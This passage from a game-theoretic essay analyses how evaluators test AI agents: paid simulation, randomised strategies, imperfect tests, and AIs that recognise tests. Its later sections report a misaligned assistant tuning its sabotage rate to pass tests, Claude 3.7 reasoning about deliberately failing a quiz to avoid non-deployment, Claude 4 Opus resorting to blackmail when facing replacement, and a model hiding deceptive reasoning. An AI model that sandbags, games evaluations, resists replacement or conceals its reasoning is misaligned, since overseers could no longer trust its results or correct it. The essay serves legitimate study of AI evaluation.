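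In the commitment game, Bob's control over the fee makes things worse for Alice, because simulation harms her and he benefits from lowering the fee. He could even pay her 0.1 to simulate him, leaving him with 1.9 instead of 1 and her with 1.1 instead of 2. Alice would rather he had never made the offer, but once he has, accepting is better for her whatever he plays. The same is true in Chicken, where Bob would gladly publish the code of a car that never swerves. The objection therefore works against the examples in which simulation hurts Bob, provided he can hide what he needs to, but not against those in which it hurts only Alice.

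The choice between two games is harder for Bob to fix, because his robot must be difficult to analyse, but not too difficult. He might do better to control *what* Alice can learn. Suppose she could pay 0.5 to find out which game he has chosen, but not his number or password. She would walk out on the guessing game and cooperate in the joint project, as in a trust game. By the formulas for trust games, she would average about 99.2 and Bob 100, which is better for both than a fee of 101 for full access. But this only works if Bob can reveal one part of his plans without exposing the rest, and the 2023 paper warns that being open to simulation may conflict with protecting privacy and trade secrets.

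## When the evaluated player can randomise unpredictably

In the password example, simulation does harm because it predicts even the result of a random choice. This is a strong assumption, because a robot can take its random numbers from a physical source, such as a quantum generator, and then nobody can predict the draw by reading the robot's code or running a copy. Alice might learn from the code that the robot will steal from her one time in a hundred, but not whether it will steal this time.

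Kovařík and colleagues studied this weaker kind of evaluation, called mixed-strategy simulation, in their 2024 paper. Alice learns only the probability that the robot will take each action, and the rest of the model stays the same.

### One random robot or a random choice of robots

Suppose Alice plays rock-paper-scissors against Bob's robot. Bob could send a single robot that picks each throw with probability one third. Mixed-strategy simulation tells Alice these probabilities, which don't help her. Or Bob could keep three robots, one that always throws rock, one that always throws paper and one that always throws scissors, and pick one at random to send. If Alice simulates that robot, she learns its throw and wins.

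These two strategies look identical to someone who doesn't simulate, because each throw comes up a third of the time in both. They differ in whether Bob or the robot randomises. Alice can inspect only the robot, and she does so after Bob has made his random choice but before the robot makes its own. The difference didn't matter under pure-strategy simulation, because Alice could predict both.

Bob's strategy is therefore a probability distribution over robots, each of which may be a probability distribution over actions. Kovařík and colleagues call this a meta-strategy. In one of their examples, Bob sends the fully random robot 30% of the time and a robot that always plays rock 70% of the time, so rock comes up 80% of the time overall. Simulation would be worth nothing to Alice here, because paper beats the rock robot and does as well as anything else against the random one. She has a reason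 to simulate only if no single action is a best response to every robot Bob might send.

Bob can always remove that reason by putting all his randomness into one robot. In equilibrium, Alice knows which robot he sends, so simulating it would tell her nothing new. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that every equilibrium of the base game survives at any positive fee. Pure-strategy simulation, by contrast, removes any equilibrium in which the information is worth more than the fee. For example, the two friends who randomise over cafés in Paris can no longer do so if the fee for pure-strategy simulation is low. With mixed-strategy simulation they still can, if the evaluated friend sends a robot that does the randomising.

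Mixed-strategy simulation can therefore add equilibria but never remove them. The paper calls it helpful if, at every sufficiently low fee, it adds an equilibrium in which both players do strictly better than in any equilibrium of the base game. The simulation might also add equilibria worse than the old ones, which the paper mentions but mostly leaves aside.

### Why cooperation collapses in the trust game

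In the 2024 paper's trust game, an honest deal pays Alice and Bob 20 each, and a theft moves 100 from Alice to Bob. When simulation costs 2 and reveals the exact action, Alice averages 17.6 and Bob averages 20.

Now suppose simulation reveals only probabilities. Instead of sending a robot that always cooperates, Bob might send one that cooperates 99% of the time. If Alice simulates it, she will still want to trust it, since that pays her 18.8 on average. Bob can therefore steal occasionally without losing her trust, and the same reasoning lets him steal more often. At a cooperation rate of *p*, trusting pays Alice 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 120*p* − 100. At 85% this comes to 2, which just covers her simulation fee.

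Bob can go below 85%, even though Alice then loses money by simulating and trusting, because when she decides whether to trust the robot she has already spent the fee and can't get it back. Suppose she finds that the robot cooperates 84% of the time. Trusting it earns her 0.8, which leaves her 1.2 behind after the fee, while walking out leaves her 2 behind. She would like Bob to believe that she will refuse such a robot, but once she has paid, refusing makes her worse off.

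Bob can therefore lower the rate to 100/120, or 83.3%, where Alice's expected payoff from trusting is zero. This robot passes her inspection as well as an honest one does, and when she trusts it, he gets 33.3 on average instead of 20, so he never has a reason to send a more honest robot.

If he sends anything less honest, Alice will walk out after simulating it, so he might as well send a robot that always steals and hope that she doesn't simulate. That leaves only two robots worth sending, the 83.3% robot and the one that always steals. If Alice simulates, she will trust the first and walk out on the second, and either way she ends up with −2. She does better to walk out at once, so she never simulates. The game is then the same as it was without simulation, and both players get nothing.

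A lower fee doesn't help, because even if simulation cost only a cent, Alice would be a cent worse off for using it. If it were free, she could simulate every time and Bob could always send the 83.3% robot, but she would still average zero, while he would average 33.3.

The argument assumes that Alice trusts the robot when she is indifferent. This assumption matters little, because Bob could send a robot that cooperates 83.4% of the time. Alice would then strictly prefer to trust it, but would gain only 0.08 by doing so, far less than her fee.

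The earlier theorem, that low-cost simulation helps both players in generalised trust games, covers only games with a finite number of actions. The trust game is the standard example. Kovařík and colleagues point out that learning a robot's probabilities is like learning its exact action in a larger game where every possible cooperation rate is a separate action. In that larger game, Bob would most like to commit to cooperating 83.3% of the time, which leaves Alice with nothing. Because a commitment by Bob no longer makes her better off, the larger game isn't a generalised trust game.

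### Robots that see Alice's move first

A broader negative result covers the trust game. Suppose Alice moves first, and Bob's robot sees her move before it acts. Kovařík and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.1 that in such games, mixed-strategy simulation never adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium of the base game. The trust game fits this description even if both players choose at the same time. The robot's choice matters only if Alice trusts it, so it loses nothing by waiting to see whether she does.

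The proof depends on the highest payoff that Alice can guarantee herself whatever Bob does. In the trust game this is zero, which she gets by walking out. A robot that sees her move can respond differently to each one, so Bob can choose the move he wants her to make. If she makes it, the robot gives her only her guaranteed payoff. If she makes any other move, the robot does whatever is best for Bob. When Alice simulates this robot, she finds that she can do no better than the move Bob has chosen. She ends up with her guaranteed payoff minus the fee, which is less than she could have guaranteed herself without simulating.

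The theorem's second condition is that the robot never picks a response when another would be better for both players. Among the remaining responses, whatever is better for Bob is worse for Alice, and the proof relies on this throughout. The paper's abstract omits the condition, so its claim that mixed-strategy simulation does not help in *any* game where the robot's action can depend on Alice's is broader than what the theorem shows.

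### A safer way to trust

Alice's problem in the trust game is that her only alternative to trusting the robot is worth nothing. Kovařík and colleagues therefore give her another one. Alice can trust the robot partially, for example by secretly registering her business in a place with higher taxes but more secure banks. An honest deal then earns less, but the robot can also steal much less:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
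|---|---|---|
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice trusts partially** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Alice trusts fully** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |

The robot cannot tell full trust from partial trust. Without simulation, the new option does not change the outcome. Bob still does better by stealing if there is any chance that Alice will trust him, so she walks out.

With simulation, Bob can again start from an honest robot and lower its cooperation rate, but he has to stop earlier this time because Alice will switch to partial trust well before she walks out. Her expected payoff is 20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) from full trust and 10*p* − 25(1 − *p*) from partial trust. These are equal when *p* = 75/85, or 88.2%. (The paper prints 88.3%, which doesn't match the fraction printed beside it, and 83.5% instead of 83.3% in the earlier example.) At this rate Bob averages 29.4 if Alice trusts his robot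 fully but only 11.8 if she trusts it partially, so he doesn't want to go any lower.

Alice averages 5.9 from a robot like this, which is more than the fee. But Bob can't send it every time, because Alice would know what she was getting and would stop paying to check. At 88.2%, partial trust is as good for her as full trust, so she could trust every robot partially, and Bob would switch to sending thieves. Both therefore have to randomise, as in the ordinary simulation equilibrium. Bob mostly sends the 88.2% robot but sometimes sends a pure thief. Alice sometimes simulates the robot and then either trusts it fully or walks out. Otherwise, she trusts it partially without simulating it.

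The paper describes this equilibrium without working out how often each of these things happens, but the numbers follow from the payoffs. Let *d* be the probability that Bob sends a thief. Alice's two options pay:

- Trust partially without looking: 5.9(1 − *d*) − 25*d*
- Simulate: 5.9(1 − *d*) − 2

They are equal when 25*d* = 2, so Bob sends a thief 8% of the time. We can find how often Alice simulates by comparing Bob's two robots. The 88.2% robot earns him 29.4 if she simulates and 11.8 if she doesn't, while the thief earns him nothing if she simulates and 25 if she doesn't. The two robots earn him the same on average when she simulates nine times in 29, or 31% of the time. Alice then averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2.

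Neither Alice nor Bob can do better. If Alice fully trusted every robot without evaluating it, she would lose 2.6 on average. Bob has infinitely many other robots to choose from, but Kovařík and colleagues prove that any game of this kind can be analysed using a finite number of them. Here the only other candidate is a robot that cooperates 71.4% of the time, the rate that makes Alice indifferent between partial trust and walking out. It would earn Bob 14.3, while a fully honest robot would earn him only 13.1.

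As before, the rate of pure thieves is proportional to the fee, and Bob's average doesn't depend on the fee. Alice's average is 5.9 − 1.24*c*, so she benefits from the equilibrium only if simulation costs less than about 4.8. Even when simulation is almost free, she gets no more than 5.9, because the robots that pass her inspection still steal from her 11.8% of the time.

The table shows how much both players lose when simulation reveals only probabilities and the fee is 2. Alice's average is listed first. Where simulation helps, the figures are for the simulation equilibrium.

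| | Simulation reveals the exact action | Simulation reveals only probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 17.6, 20 | 0, 0 |
| With partial trust | 17.6, 20 | 3.4, 17.2 |

Partial trust makes no difference in the first column, since Alice never uses it there. In the second column, she and Bob would have no deal without it. Bob would still gain from commitment. If he could openly bind himself to the 88.2% robot, Alice would trust it fully every time and he would average 29.4.

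### Which kinds of partial trust help

Theorem 5.4 of the 2024 paper extends this example to games with any number of levels of trust. The robot can cooperate or defect by stealing, and Alice can always walk out, which gives both players a payoff of zero. At every level of trust, both players gain if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses if it defects, which is always tempting for Bob. With more trust, both players gain more from cooperation, but the robot can also steal more. The paper adds a technical condition about ties. In such games, cheap mixed-strategy simulation helps both players if two further conditions hold.

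The first is that some lower level of trust must offer Alice a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust does. In the example, full trust risks 100 to gain 20 and partial trust risks 25 to gain 10, so partial trust halves her risk for each unit of gain. Lending Bob half as much money would not be enough, because Alice would gain 10 from an honest robot and lose 50 to a thief, which is the same ratio as full trust. Bob could then lower the chance of honesty to 83.3%, where full trust, half trust and walking out would all be worth zero to her. Partial trust has to reduce her possible loss by a larger proportion than her gain, as a more secure bank does.

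The second condition is that Bob's payoff from an honest deal under full trust must be high enough relative to his other payoffs. Suppose that full trust paid him only 11 for honesty and 26 for theft, with everything else unchanged. The 88.2% robot would then earn him at most 12.8, whatever Alice did. The 71.4% robot would earn him at least 14.3 unless she walked out without looking. Full trust would be worth so little more to him than partial trust that he would settle for partial trust and steal more often. Alice would again earn nothing from the robots that pass inspection, and she would stop simulating.

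Both conditions concern the payoffs, but the theorem also depends on what the robot can observe. If it could see whether Alice trusted it fully or partially, Theorem 5.1 would apply. Bob would program the robot to steal whenever she trusted it partially and to cooperate 83.3% of the time when she trusted it fully. Partial trust would then be useless to Alice, and so would simulation.

### Coordination

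Alice may also want to simulate a robot to find out where it is going. Kovařík and colleagues first look at games where this is all that matters. Each player picks one of several options, and both gain if they pick the same one and get nothing otherwise.

Suppose simulation costs 0.1 in the Battle of the Sexes, where meeting at an event gives 2 to the player who prefers it and 1 to the other. In the only equilibrium in which Alice simulates, Bob sends a robot to Alice's favourite event 90% of the time and to his own 10% of the time. Alice simulates half the time and otherwise goes straight to her favourite. She averages 1.8 and he averages 1.

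This is better for both than randomising independently, which gives them 2/3 each. But it is no better than agreeing to meet at her favourite, where she would get 2 and he would get the same 1. Proposition 5.7 shows that this is typical. If the fee is low enough, a coordination game has at least one simulation equilibrium, and every such equilibrium is better for both players than the one in which they randomise over all the options. But Alice always gets less than she would at her favourite option, and Bob gets less than he would at his unless Bob has several options that are equally good for him. Simulation therefore gives the players nothing they couldn't have had by settling on a good equilibrium of the base game.

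The paper also says that mixed-strategy simulation can prevent the worst equilibria of these games, but this is true only in a limited sense. If Bob chooses at random between a robot that goes to one event and a robot that goes to the other, Alice will choose to simulate the robot to find out which one he has sent, and they will stop missing each other. But if he sends a single robot that chooses at random when it sets off, she can't use simulation to find out where it will go, so the old equilibrium, in which they often miss each other, remains.

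### Coordination and trust together

Simulation is more useful when the players need to coordinate and also have a problem with trust. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob's robot each choose between two projects or opt out. Opting out yields 1. If they choose different projects, both get nothing. If they choose the same one, they play a trust game in which an honest deal gives each of them 20, while with a theft Alice loses 99 and Bob gains 40. Alice can still walk out at this stage, which leaves her with 9 in the first project or 10 in the second, but Bob then loses 99.

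Without simulation, Alice and Bob both opt out. Bob would steal if Alice trusted him, so she would walk out of any project they started, and he would lose 99.

With mixed-strategy simulation, Bob can again steal as often as Alice will tolerate. His robot has to cooperate 90.8% of the time in the first project for Alice to find it worth trusting, and 91.6% in the second, where she has slightly more to gain by walking out. Bob averages 21.8 from the first project and 21.7 from the second, so he slightly prefers the first, while Alice prefers the second.

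That small disagreement is enough to keep her simulating. At a fee of 0.9, the payoffs imply an equilibrium in which Bob sends a robot for the second project 90% of the time and one for the first project 10% of the time. Alice simulates 99% of the time and otherwise chooses the second project and trusts the robot. She averages 9 and Bob averages 21.7, compared with 1 each if they opt out. Alice simulates to learn which project to choose, but this also protects her from theft. If Bob sent a pure thief, she would almost certainly find out and walk out of the project, and he would lose 99.

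Theorem 5.9 gives two conditions under which this works in general. First, Bob and Alice must have different best projects, when each project is judged by what it would pay if Bob could commit to his robot's probabilities. If they had the same best project, he would always choose it and she would have nothing to learn. Second, Bob must lose enough when Alice walks out of a project, because otherwise he might risk a theft in the hope that she won't look.

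The first condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the two projects were identical and Alice got 10 if she walked out of either. If Bob chose between them at random, Alice would simulate every time to find out which he had chosen, as she did in the game with two honest AIs, and would average 10 minus the fee. Kovařík and colleagues use a similar pair of identical trust games in their proof that it is hard to tell whether simulation helps.

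In this game and in the one with partial trust, Bob can't reduce Alice's payoff to what she would get without simulation. Once she knows which project the robot has chosen, she can walk out with 9 or 10, so he has to leave her at least that much. With partial trust he has to leave her 5.9. In the trust game he doesn't have to leave her anything, so even the smallest fee deters her.

### Keeping a secret

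So far, Bob's ability to randomise has only made simulation less useful. It can also make simulation safer for him, because a randomly chosen password stays secret if Alice can learn only probabilities. This works only if the robot chooses the password. If Bob drew it himself and built it into the robot, Alice would find it.

Kovařík and colleagues use this to prove that in some games mixed-strategy simulation helps both players but pure-strategy simulation does not (Theorem 5.11). They start with the partial-trust game, allow Bob to opt out and add a password that protects his profits. If Alice can predict the password, Bob opts out, which in this game is worse for both of them than Alice walking out. If she can learn only probabilities, his password is safe, and a simulation equilibrium still makes both better off than without simulation.

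The theorem shows that such games exist but gives no general test for recognising them. The example depends on a secret that Bob can protect by randomising, and also on partial trust, since a password alone would not secure cooperation in the plain trust game. Still, neither kind of simulation is always better than the other, because more accurate evaluation helps both players in the trust game but hurts both in this example.

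### Does randomisation make evaluation useless?

Kovařík has since become more pessimistic than the paper. He has said informally that unpredictable randomisation will make evaluation useless without another tool, such as the ability to make commitments. His reason is the same one that applies in the trust game. If the robot can randomise, Bob can choose from a continuous range of cooperation rates, so he can pick the exact rate at which Alice is barely willing to deal with him. Because she decides after paying for the simulation, she ends up worse off than if she had walked out at the start.

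As a general claim, this conflicts with the paper's own theorems. Alice and Bob both gain from simulation in the partial-trust game and in the game with two projects, without anyone having made a commitment.

It is easier to defend as a practical judgement. The result on partial trust requires that the robot can't tell how far Alice trusts it. An AI that manages her money would often know how much it could access, and an AI that works on her computer could usually see its permissions. If it can adjust its behaviour to match, Theorem 5.1 is more relevant. Even when the robot can't tell, Alice gains much less than she would from learning its exact action, and a moderately expensive evaluation would wipe out the gain.

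The two-project game is harder to dismiss, because Alice has a reason to look that is unrelated to honesty. Someone who tests software often wants to know how to use it as well as whether it is safe. But the example also gives Alice a good payoff for quitting a project after it has started, and gives Bob a heavy loss if she does. Without these payoffs, Bob could again leave her with almost nothing, or risk sending a thief.

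The negative result also makes a demanding assumption, that Alice will hire a robot she knows will steal from her one time in six, simply because she has already paid to find this out. If she could commit to a pass mark and refuse any robot that cooperated less often, Bob would have to send her a better one.

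## Imperfect tests and players that recognise them

In the models so far, evaluation is always accurate, even when it reveals only a robot's probabilities. But a programmer who runs Bobble's AI in a sandbox may see a thief behave perfectly, either by chance or because the AI can tell that it is in a sandbox. Alice can tolerate some chance errors, but her test can become worthless if the AI recognises it.

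### When some thieves pass

In the original trust game, an honest deal pays Alice and Bobble 25 each, a theft costs Alice 100 and pays Bobble 150, and the programmer charges 7. Suppose an honest AI always passes the programmer's test, a thief passes with probability *b*, and Alice trusts any AI that passes. The figures below are a calculation from these payoffs, not a published result.

Let *s* be the probability that Alice tests. She catches a thief only if she tests and the test works, which has probability *s*(1 − *b*). Theft therefore pays Bobble 150 × (1 − *s*(1 − *b*)) on average, while honesty pays 25. The two are equal when

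*s* = (5/6) ÷ (1 − *b*)

Let *d* be the probability that Bobble sends a thief. The test saves Alice 100 only if the AI is a thief and the test catches it, so she is indifferent when 100*d*(1 − *b*) = 7, or

*d* = 0.07 ÷ (1 − *b*)

| Thieves that pass | Alice tests | Bobble defects | Alice's average | Bobble's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 1 in 10 | 92.6% | 7.8% | 15.3 | 25 |
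| 1 in 6 | 100% | 8.4% | 14.5 | 25 |

The errors do little damage until more than one thief in six passes the test. Beyond that, even testing every time cannot deter Bobble, because a thief earns Bobble more than 150/6 = 25 on average. Bobble then prefers to steal whenever there is any chance of a deal, so Alice walks out and both get nothing.

A cheaper test would not restore the deal, since the fee doesn't affect this limit. The limit is Bobble's payoff from honesty divided by its payoff from theft. If a theft paid 300, Alice could tolerate at most one thief in twelve passing the test. A larger payoff from theft only makes Alice test more often if the test is perfect, but it can end the deal if the test is imperfect.

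An honest AI may also fail the test by mistake. If 10% of honest AIs fail and 10% of thieves pass, Alice tests 94% of the time and Bobble steals 10.3% of the time. Alice averages 12.2. Bobble's average also drops, to 22.6, because some of its honest deals fall through.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, distinguish paid information that may be wrong from paid information that may not arrive. In the espionage games of Solan and Yariv, the signal may indicate the wrong action, and paying more makes it more reliable. In Young and Belmonte's own "oracle games", the buyer pays for a chance to learn the other player's exact action. The oracle either reveals that action or gives no answer, and the buyer knows which has happened.

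Solan and Yariv find that equilibria in which a player spies can exist even when the spying is prone to error. In games that unfold in stages, with two actions per player, whether such equilibria exist depends on how far the payoffs with commitment differ from those without it. The definition of a generalised trust game makes a similar comparison. In one of Solan and Yariv's examples, a chain store threatens to fight any new competitor. The threat is normally empty, because sharing the market is more profitable once a competitor has arrived. When spying is cheap enough, some stores fight and others give way.

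Young and Belmonte show how the price of information affects how much of it a player buys. In one of their games, player A wins 1 from player B if both choose the first option, 2 if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. When A cannot buy information, each player chooses the first option two thirds of the time. Suppose a payment of *x* gives A a √*x* chance of learning B's choice. A then pays 1/9 for a one-in-three chance, and B behaves as before. If the same payment buys twice the chance, A pays only 1/16 for an even chance, and B chooses the riskier second option an eighth of the time instead of a third. As information becomes cheaper, price ranges in which A buys more of it alternate with ranges in which B shifts to safer choices. If A instead pays a fixed fee for certain information, only the evaluated player, B, changes behaviour within a price range.

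In the trust game, Alice does better with a test that is often inconclusive than with one that always gives an answer but often passes thieves. If the test wrongly passes half of all thieves, Alice and Bobble make no deal. Suppose instead that the programmer's test is inconclusive half the time, whatever the AI is like, and correct otherwise. The payoffs then imply an equilibrium in which Bobble steals 20% of the time, while Alice always tests and trusts one in five of the AIs whose results are inconclusive. Alice averages 3 and Bobble averages 15.

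*Dynamic Test Design* (2026) models an agent who can work to pass an evaluator's tests. It finds that the evaluator gains nothing by deliberately adding errors in the hope that a dishonest agent will put less effort into faking. The result doesn't cover errors she can't avoid.

Young and Belmonte also cite an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter in which people paid to learn an opponent's strategy even though knowing it would not affect their choice. If Alice were like them, she might keep testing an AI she was already sure she could trust.

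### Repeating the test

Alice could repeat a test that misses too many thieves. Suppose three thieves in ten pass, which is too many for a single test to support a deal. If the errors are independent, only 9% of thieves pass twice, well below the limit of one in six. But after one clean result, Alice will pay for a second test only if at least 10% of the AIs that passed the first are thieves. In the resulting equilibrium, Bobble steals 27% of the time, and Alice repeats the test after 63% of clean results and averages just 3.1.

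This depends on the errors being independent. A Volkswagen diesel that switched to its low-emission mode for one laboratory test would have switched for the next one too.

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies an evaluator who can keep an AI from recognising tests by making every test look exactly like the real task. She can run many copies of the AI, none of which remembers what the others did, a condition game theorists call imperfect recall. Each copy understands the arrangement but doesn't know whether its own task is real, so the AI has to behave well with the same probability on every task.

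In the model, the AI is either aligned or misaligned, and the evaluator knows only how likely each is. She runs *N* tests, which cost her nothing, and then decides whether to deploy the AI on the real task. A misaligned AI gets *R* for misbehaving on the real task, −1 for behaving well on it and 0 if she rejects it, so it prefers being rejected to behaving well on the real task.

Suppose the evaluator deploys only an AI that behaves well in every test. A misaligned AI that behaves well with probability *p* on each task then expects

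*p*^*N* × (*R* − (*R* + 1)*p*)

The first part is its chance of passing, and the second is what it expects from the real task. If it always misbehaves, it never gets the job. If it always behaves, it gets the job but loses 1. Its best choice lies in between:

*p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1)

For *R* = 9, this gives:

| Tests | Behaves well on each task | Passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
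| 10 | 82% | 13% |
| 100 | 89% | about 1 in 100,000 |

Chen and colleagues distinguish two effects of testing. Screening is when the evaluator catches a misaligned AI before deployment, and disciplining is when the prospect of a test makes a misaligned AI behave better, including on the real task if it is deployed. With more tests, a misaligned AI behaves better on each one but is more likely to misbehave at least once. It never behaves well more than 90% of the time, because beyond that deployment would not be worth it to the AI. Its chance of passing every test therefore falls towards zero as the number of tests grows, and almost all the AIs the evaluator deploys are aligned.

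Screening is not always the evaluator's best option. Suppose she gains *G* when the AI does the real task well and loses 1 when it does it badly. If *G* is 0.1, she wants to deploy an AI only if it behaves well at least 91% of the time. No misaligned AI will do that, so the best she can do is screen. But if *G* is 1, the threshold is only 50%. She can run a great many tests and deploy any AI that behaves well in just under 90% of them. A misaligned AI will behave just well enough to qualify, and deploying it earns her 0.8 on average, which is better than rejecting it.

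This second policy depends on commitment because the evaluator has to turn away an AI that behaves well 80% of the time, even though she would gain by deploying it. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment she can do no better than deploying every aligned AI and no misaligned ones. With enough tests she can get arbitrarily close to that result, so screening still works without commitment.

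This depends on the AI's lack of memory. An evaluator could instead let the AI remember its earlier tasks and keep it uncertain by choosing the number of tests at random. This works just as well in the long run if she can commit to the plan, but without commitment the tests become useless. On the last task that could be real, a misaligned AI knows that it is not being tested and misbehaves, so the evaluator doesn't want to deploy it there. The task before it then becomes the last that could be real, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier task.

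### The same tests in the trust game

Bobble earns 25 from an honest deal, so unlike the misaligned AI above, it would rather do the job properly than not at all. Chen and colleagues show in an appendix that with enough tests, a player like this always behaves well. For Bobble, this takes five tests for every real task, for the same reason that Alice has to simulate five times in six.

However, the original argument against guaranteed cooperation still applies to Alice because her tests are costly. It doesn't apply in Chen and colleagues' model, where tests are free.

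The coding assistant in the 2025 paper by Kovařík and colleagues falls between Chen and colleagues' misaligned AI and Bobble. It has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and if it is, it is indifferent between honest work and not being used. A company runs 1,000 tests and, if it finds no sabotage, uses the assistant 10,000 times. A strategic assistant chooses its own rate of sabotage, instead of having it fixed at 1% as in the naive argument. Its best rate is about one task in 1,000. At that rate, it has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it inserts about 10 security flaws.

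A clean record therefore still leaves a 27% chance that the assistant is misaligned. More tests would barely change this, because a misaligned assistant would respond by sabotaging less often. With 10,000 tests, it would insert only about one flaw but still pass 37% of the time, so testing is much better at limiting its sabotage than at detecting its misalignment.

### What recognition changes

The results for many tests assume that the AI can't tell a test from the real task and that the evaluator notices every instance of misbehaviour in a test. If a misaligned AI always knows which task is real, it behaves perfectly in every test and then misbehaves on the real task.

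Partial recognition is less damaging. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will still catch almost every misaligned AI if each clue the AI might see on the real task also has some minimum chance of appearing in a test. But the evaluator may need many more tests. Suppose the AI sees a clue on each task that is right 90% of the time about whether the task is real or a test. By their formulas, a misaligned AI with *R* = 9 then has about a 12% chance of passing 100 tests, compared with 1 in 100,000 without clues. To bring that chance back below 1 in 100,000, the evaluator needs almost ten times as many tests.

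Clues that amount to proof are worse for the evaluator. Suppose the AI sometimes finds proof that a task is real, such as a fact that nobody could have faked in a test, and otherwise can't tell. With *R* = 9, the critical rate is 10%. An AI that finds proof in 10% of real tasks gains 9 each time and loses 1 in the other 90%, so it breaks even by behaving well unless it finds proof. If it finds proof more often, it passes any number of tests and misbehaves only when it is certain the task is real. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that more tests help only under particular assumptions about what the AI can observe.

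How often an AI recognises a test matters much less than how often it can be sure that a task is real. If the AI recognises half of the tests, it will behave well in those, and the evaluator needs roughly twice as many tests to learn as much from the rest. The exception is an AI that recognises *every* test, because it can infer that any other task is real.

### Misbehaviour that looks like honest work

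The second assumption fails if the AI can do harm that the evaluator overlooks or puts down to an honest mistake. Kovařík and colleagues give their coding assistant a third option, "pretend", which serves the assistant's own aims as well as possible without any risk of detection. A misaligned assistant that has this option never does honest work, since pretending serves its aims better and looks the same to the evaluator. Running more tests or making them more realistic doesn't help.

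The effect on Alice depends on how much harm goes unnoticed. Her tests deter Bobble from skimming 60 from her account only if the programmer can detect the skimming. If not, Bobble will always skim, because 60 is more than 25. Alice will still accept the deal if she gains more from it than the skimming costs her.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions may fail for the tasks on which AI would be most useful. An evaluator can check a mathematical proof fairly easily and can set one as a test, but work that involves planning and acting over a long period is harder to judge and harder to imitate in a test.

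### How far AI systems recognise tests

Kovařík and colleagues argue that people evaluating AI should no longer take either assumption for granted. Their Volkswagen example shows that a machine can defeat a test by recognising it, without any reasoning. They add that some smartphones raise their performance when they detect a common benchmark. Some computer viruses try to avoid honeypots, decoy machines that antivirus companies set up to catch them. The companies have responded by making the decoys more convincing, and the two sides are now in an arms race.

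People designed those tricks, but training can produce similar behaviour without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by rewarding it when human judges approved. The hand learned to appear to grasp the object without doing so. A more realistic test would not have helped, because the problem was that the judges could not see clearly what the hand was doing.

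Language models can also work out that a task is a test. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the written reasoning of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, during a biology quiz whose instructions implied that a score above 50% would prevent the model's deployment. The model first planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that the quiz was probably a test of whether it would do so, and answered correctly. Its apparently good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of what it would have done if it had believed the threat was real.

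Examples like this show that players sometimes recognise tests, but not how often. Kovařík and colleagues cite no recognition rates. They do describe AI systems' scores on benchmarks of situational awareness (an AI's understanding of its own circumstances) as "non-trivial but also not particularly impressive". They wrote most of the paper before May 2025 and expected the scores to keep rising, so this is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

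Tests could still uncover serious misbehaviour in mid-2025. In an update from June of that year, Kovařík and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus resorted to blackmail 84% of the time when it believed that another model was about to replace it. A model that always hid its misbehaviour from evaluators would not have produced that result. But penalising bad behaviour can teach a model to hide it. When OpenAI penalised one of its reasoning models for showing deceptive reasoning, the model eventually stopped showing that reasoning but continued the bad behaviour.

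Evaluators may be able to stay ahead by making their tests more realistic or by examining a model's internal workings. Kovařík and colleagues consider both possible but unproven, since better AI would help evaluators build convincing tests and also help models see through them. A model may also try to mislead an evaluator who inspects its internals, although that could be harder than passing a standard benchmark. Well-known benchmarks have the further weakness that AI companies train their models on much of the internet, and the more useful a benchmark is, the more people write about it there.

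### Tasks that no test covers

A developer can exploit a test without deception by working only on what the test measures. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an evaluator who wants AI models to be good at everything society needs but has tests for only some of it. The developer may know of important tasks that the evaluator has never thought of. The paper proves that if the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no incentive to improve on any others. In at least some cases, society then gets a worse model than it could have had.

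For example, suppose a developer divides its effort between English and Swahili, and the model's score in each language is the square root of the share of effort that language receives. If the published test is in English, the developer puts all its effort into English, and the model scores 1 in English and 0 in Swahili. An even split would give about 0.71 in each, which is better for a society that needs both languages equally.

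Truong and colleagues propose keeping the tasks secret and picking them at random. If the developer thinks an English task and a Swahili task are equally likely, its best choice is the even split. This works even if the evaluator has no Swahili tasks, as long as the developer believes it might have some. They prove that society's loss is small when the developer's beliefs about the test are close to the true importance of each task, but a developer that expects a narrow test will still prepare for one.

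The developer also gradually learns what the tests cover. After enough rounds in which every task is in English, it will stop working on Swahili. Truong and colleagues derive an upper limit on society's loss, which grows with the number of tasks the developer has seen. With 1,000 possible tasks and 10 revealed in each round, the limit is 9% of its maximum after 10 rounds and 50% after 100. Revealing fewer tasks slows this growth but makes the scores less reliable, because the variance of an average over *k* tasks is roughly proportional to 1/*k*. New questions drawn from the same range of tasks don't solve the problem, because the developer is learning the range. The evaluator has to keep finding and adding tasks that its tests have missed, which in this example means eventually writing some in Swahili.

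## When both players can evaluate each other

Alice can inspect Bobble's AI, but Bobble has had no reason to inspect Alice, because she has no way to cheat it in the trust game. In many other situations, both sides can cheat. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With Alice's payoff first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
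|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both defect and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. One-sided evaluation doesn't change this. If Alice gives up some of her payoff to learn Bob's choice, she will defect whatever she finds, so the information is worth nothing to her and Bob has no reason to cooperate. Evaluation can help here only if a player who finds that the other will cooperate also cooperates, even though defecting would give 5 instead of 3.

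### Programs that read each other

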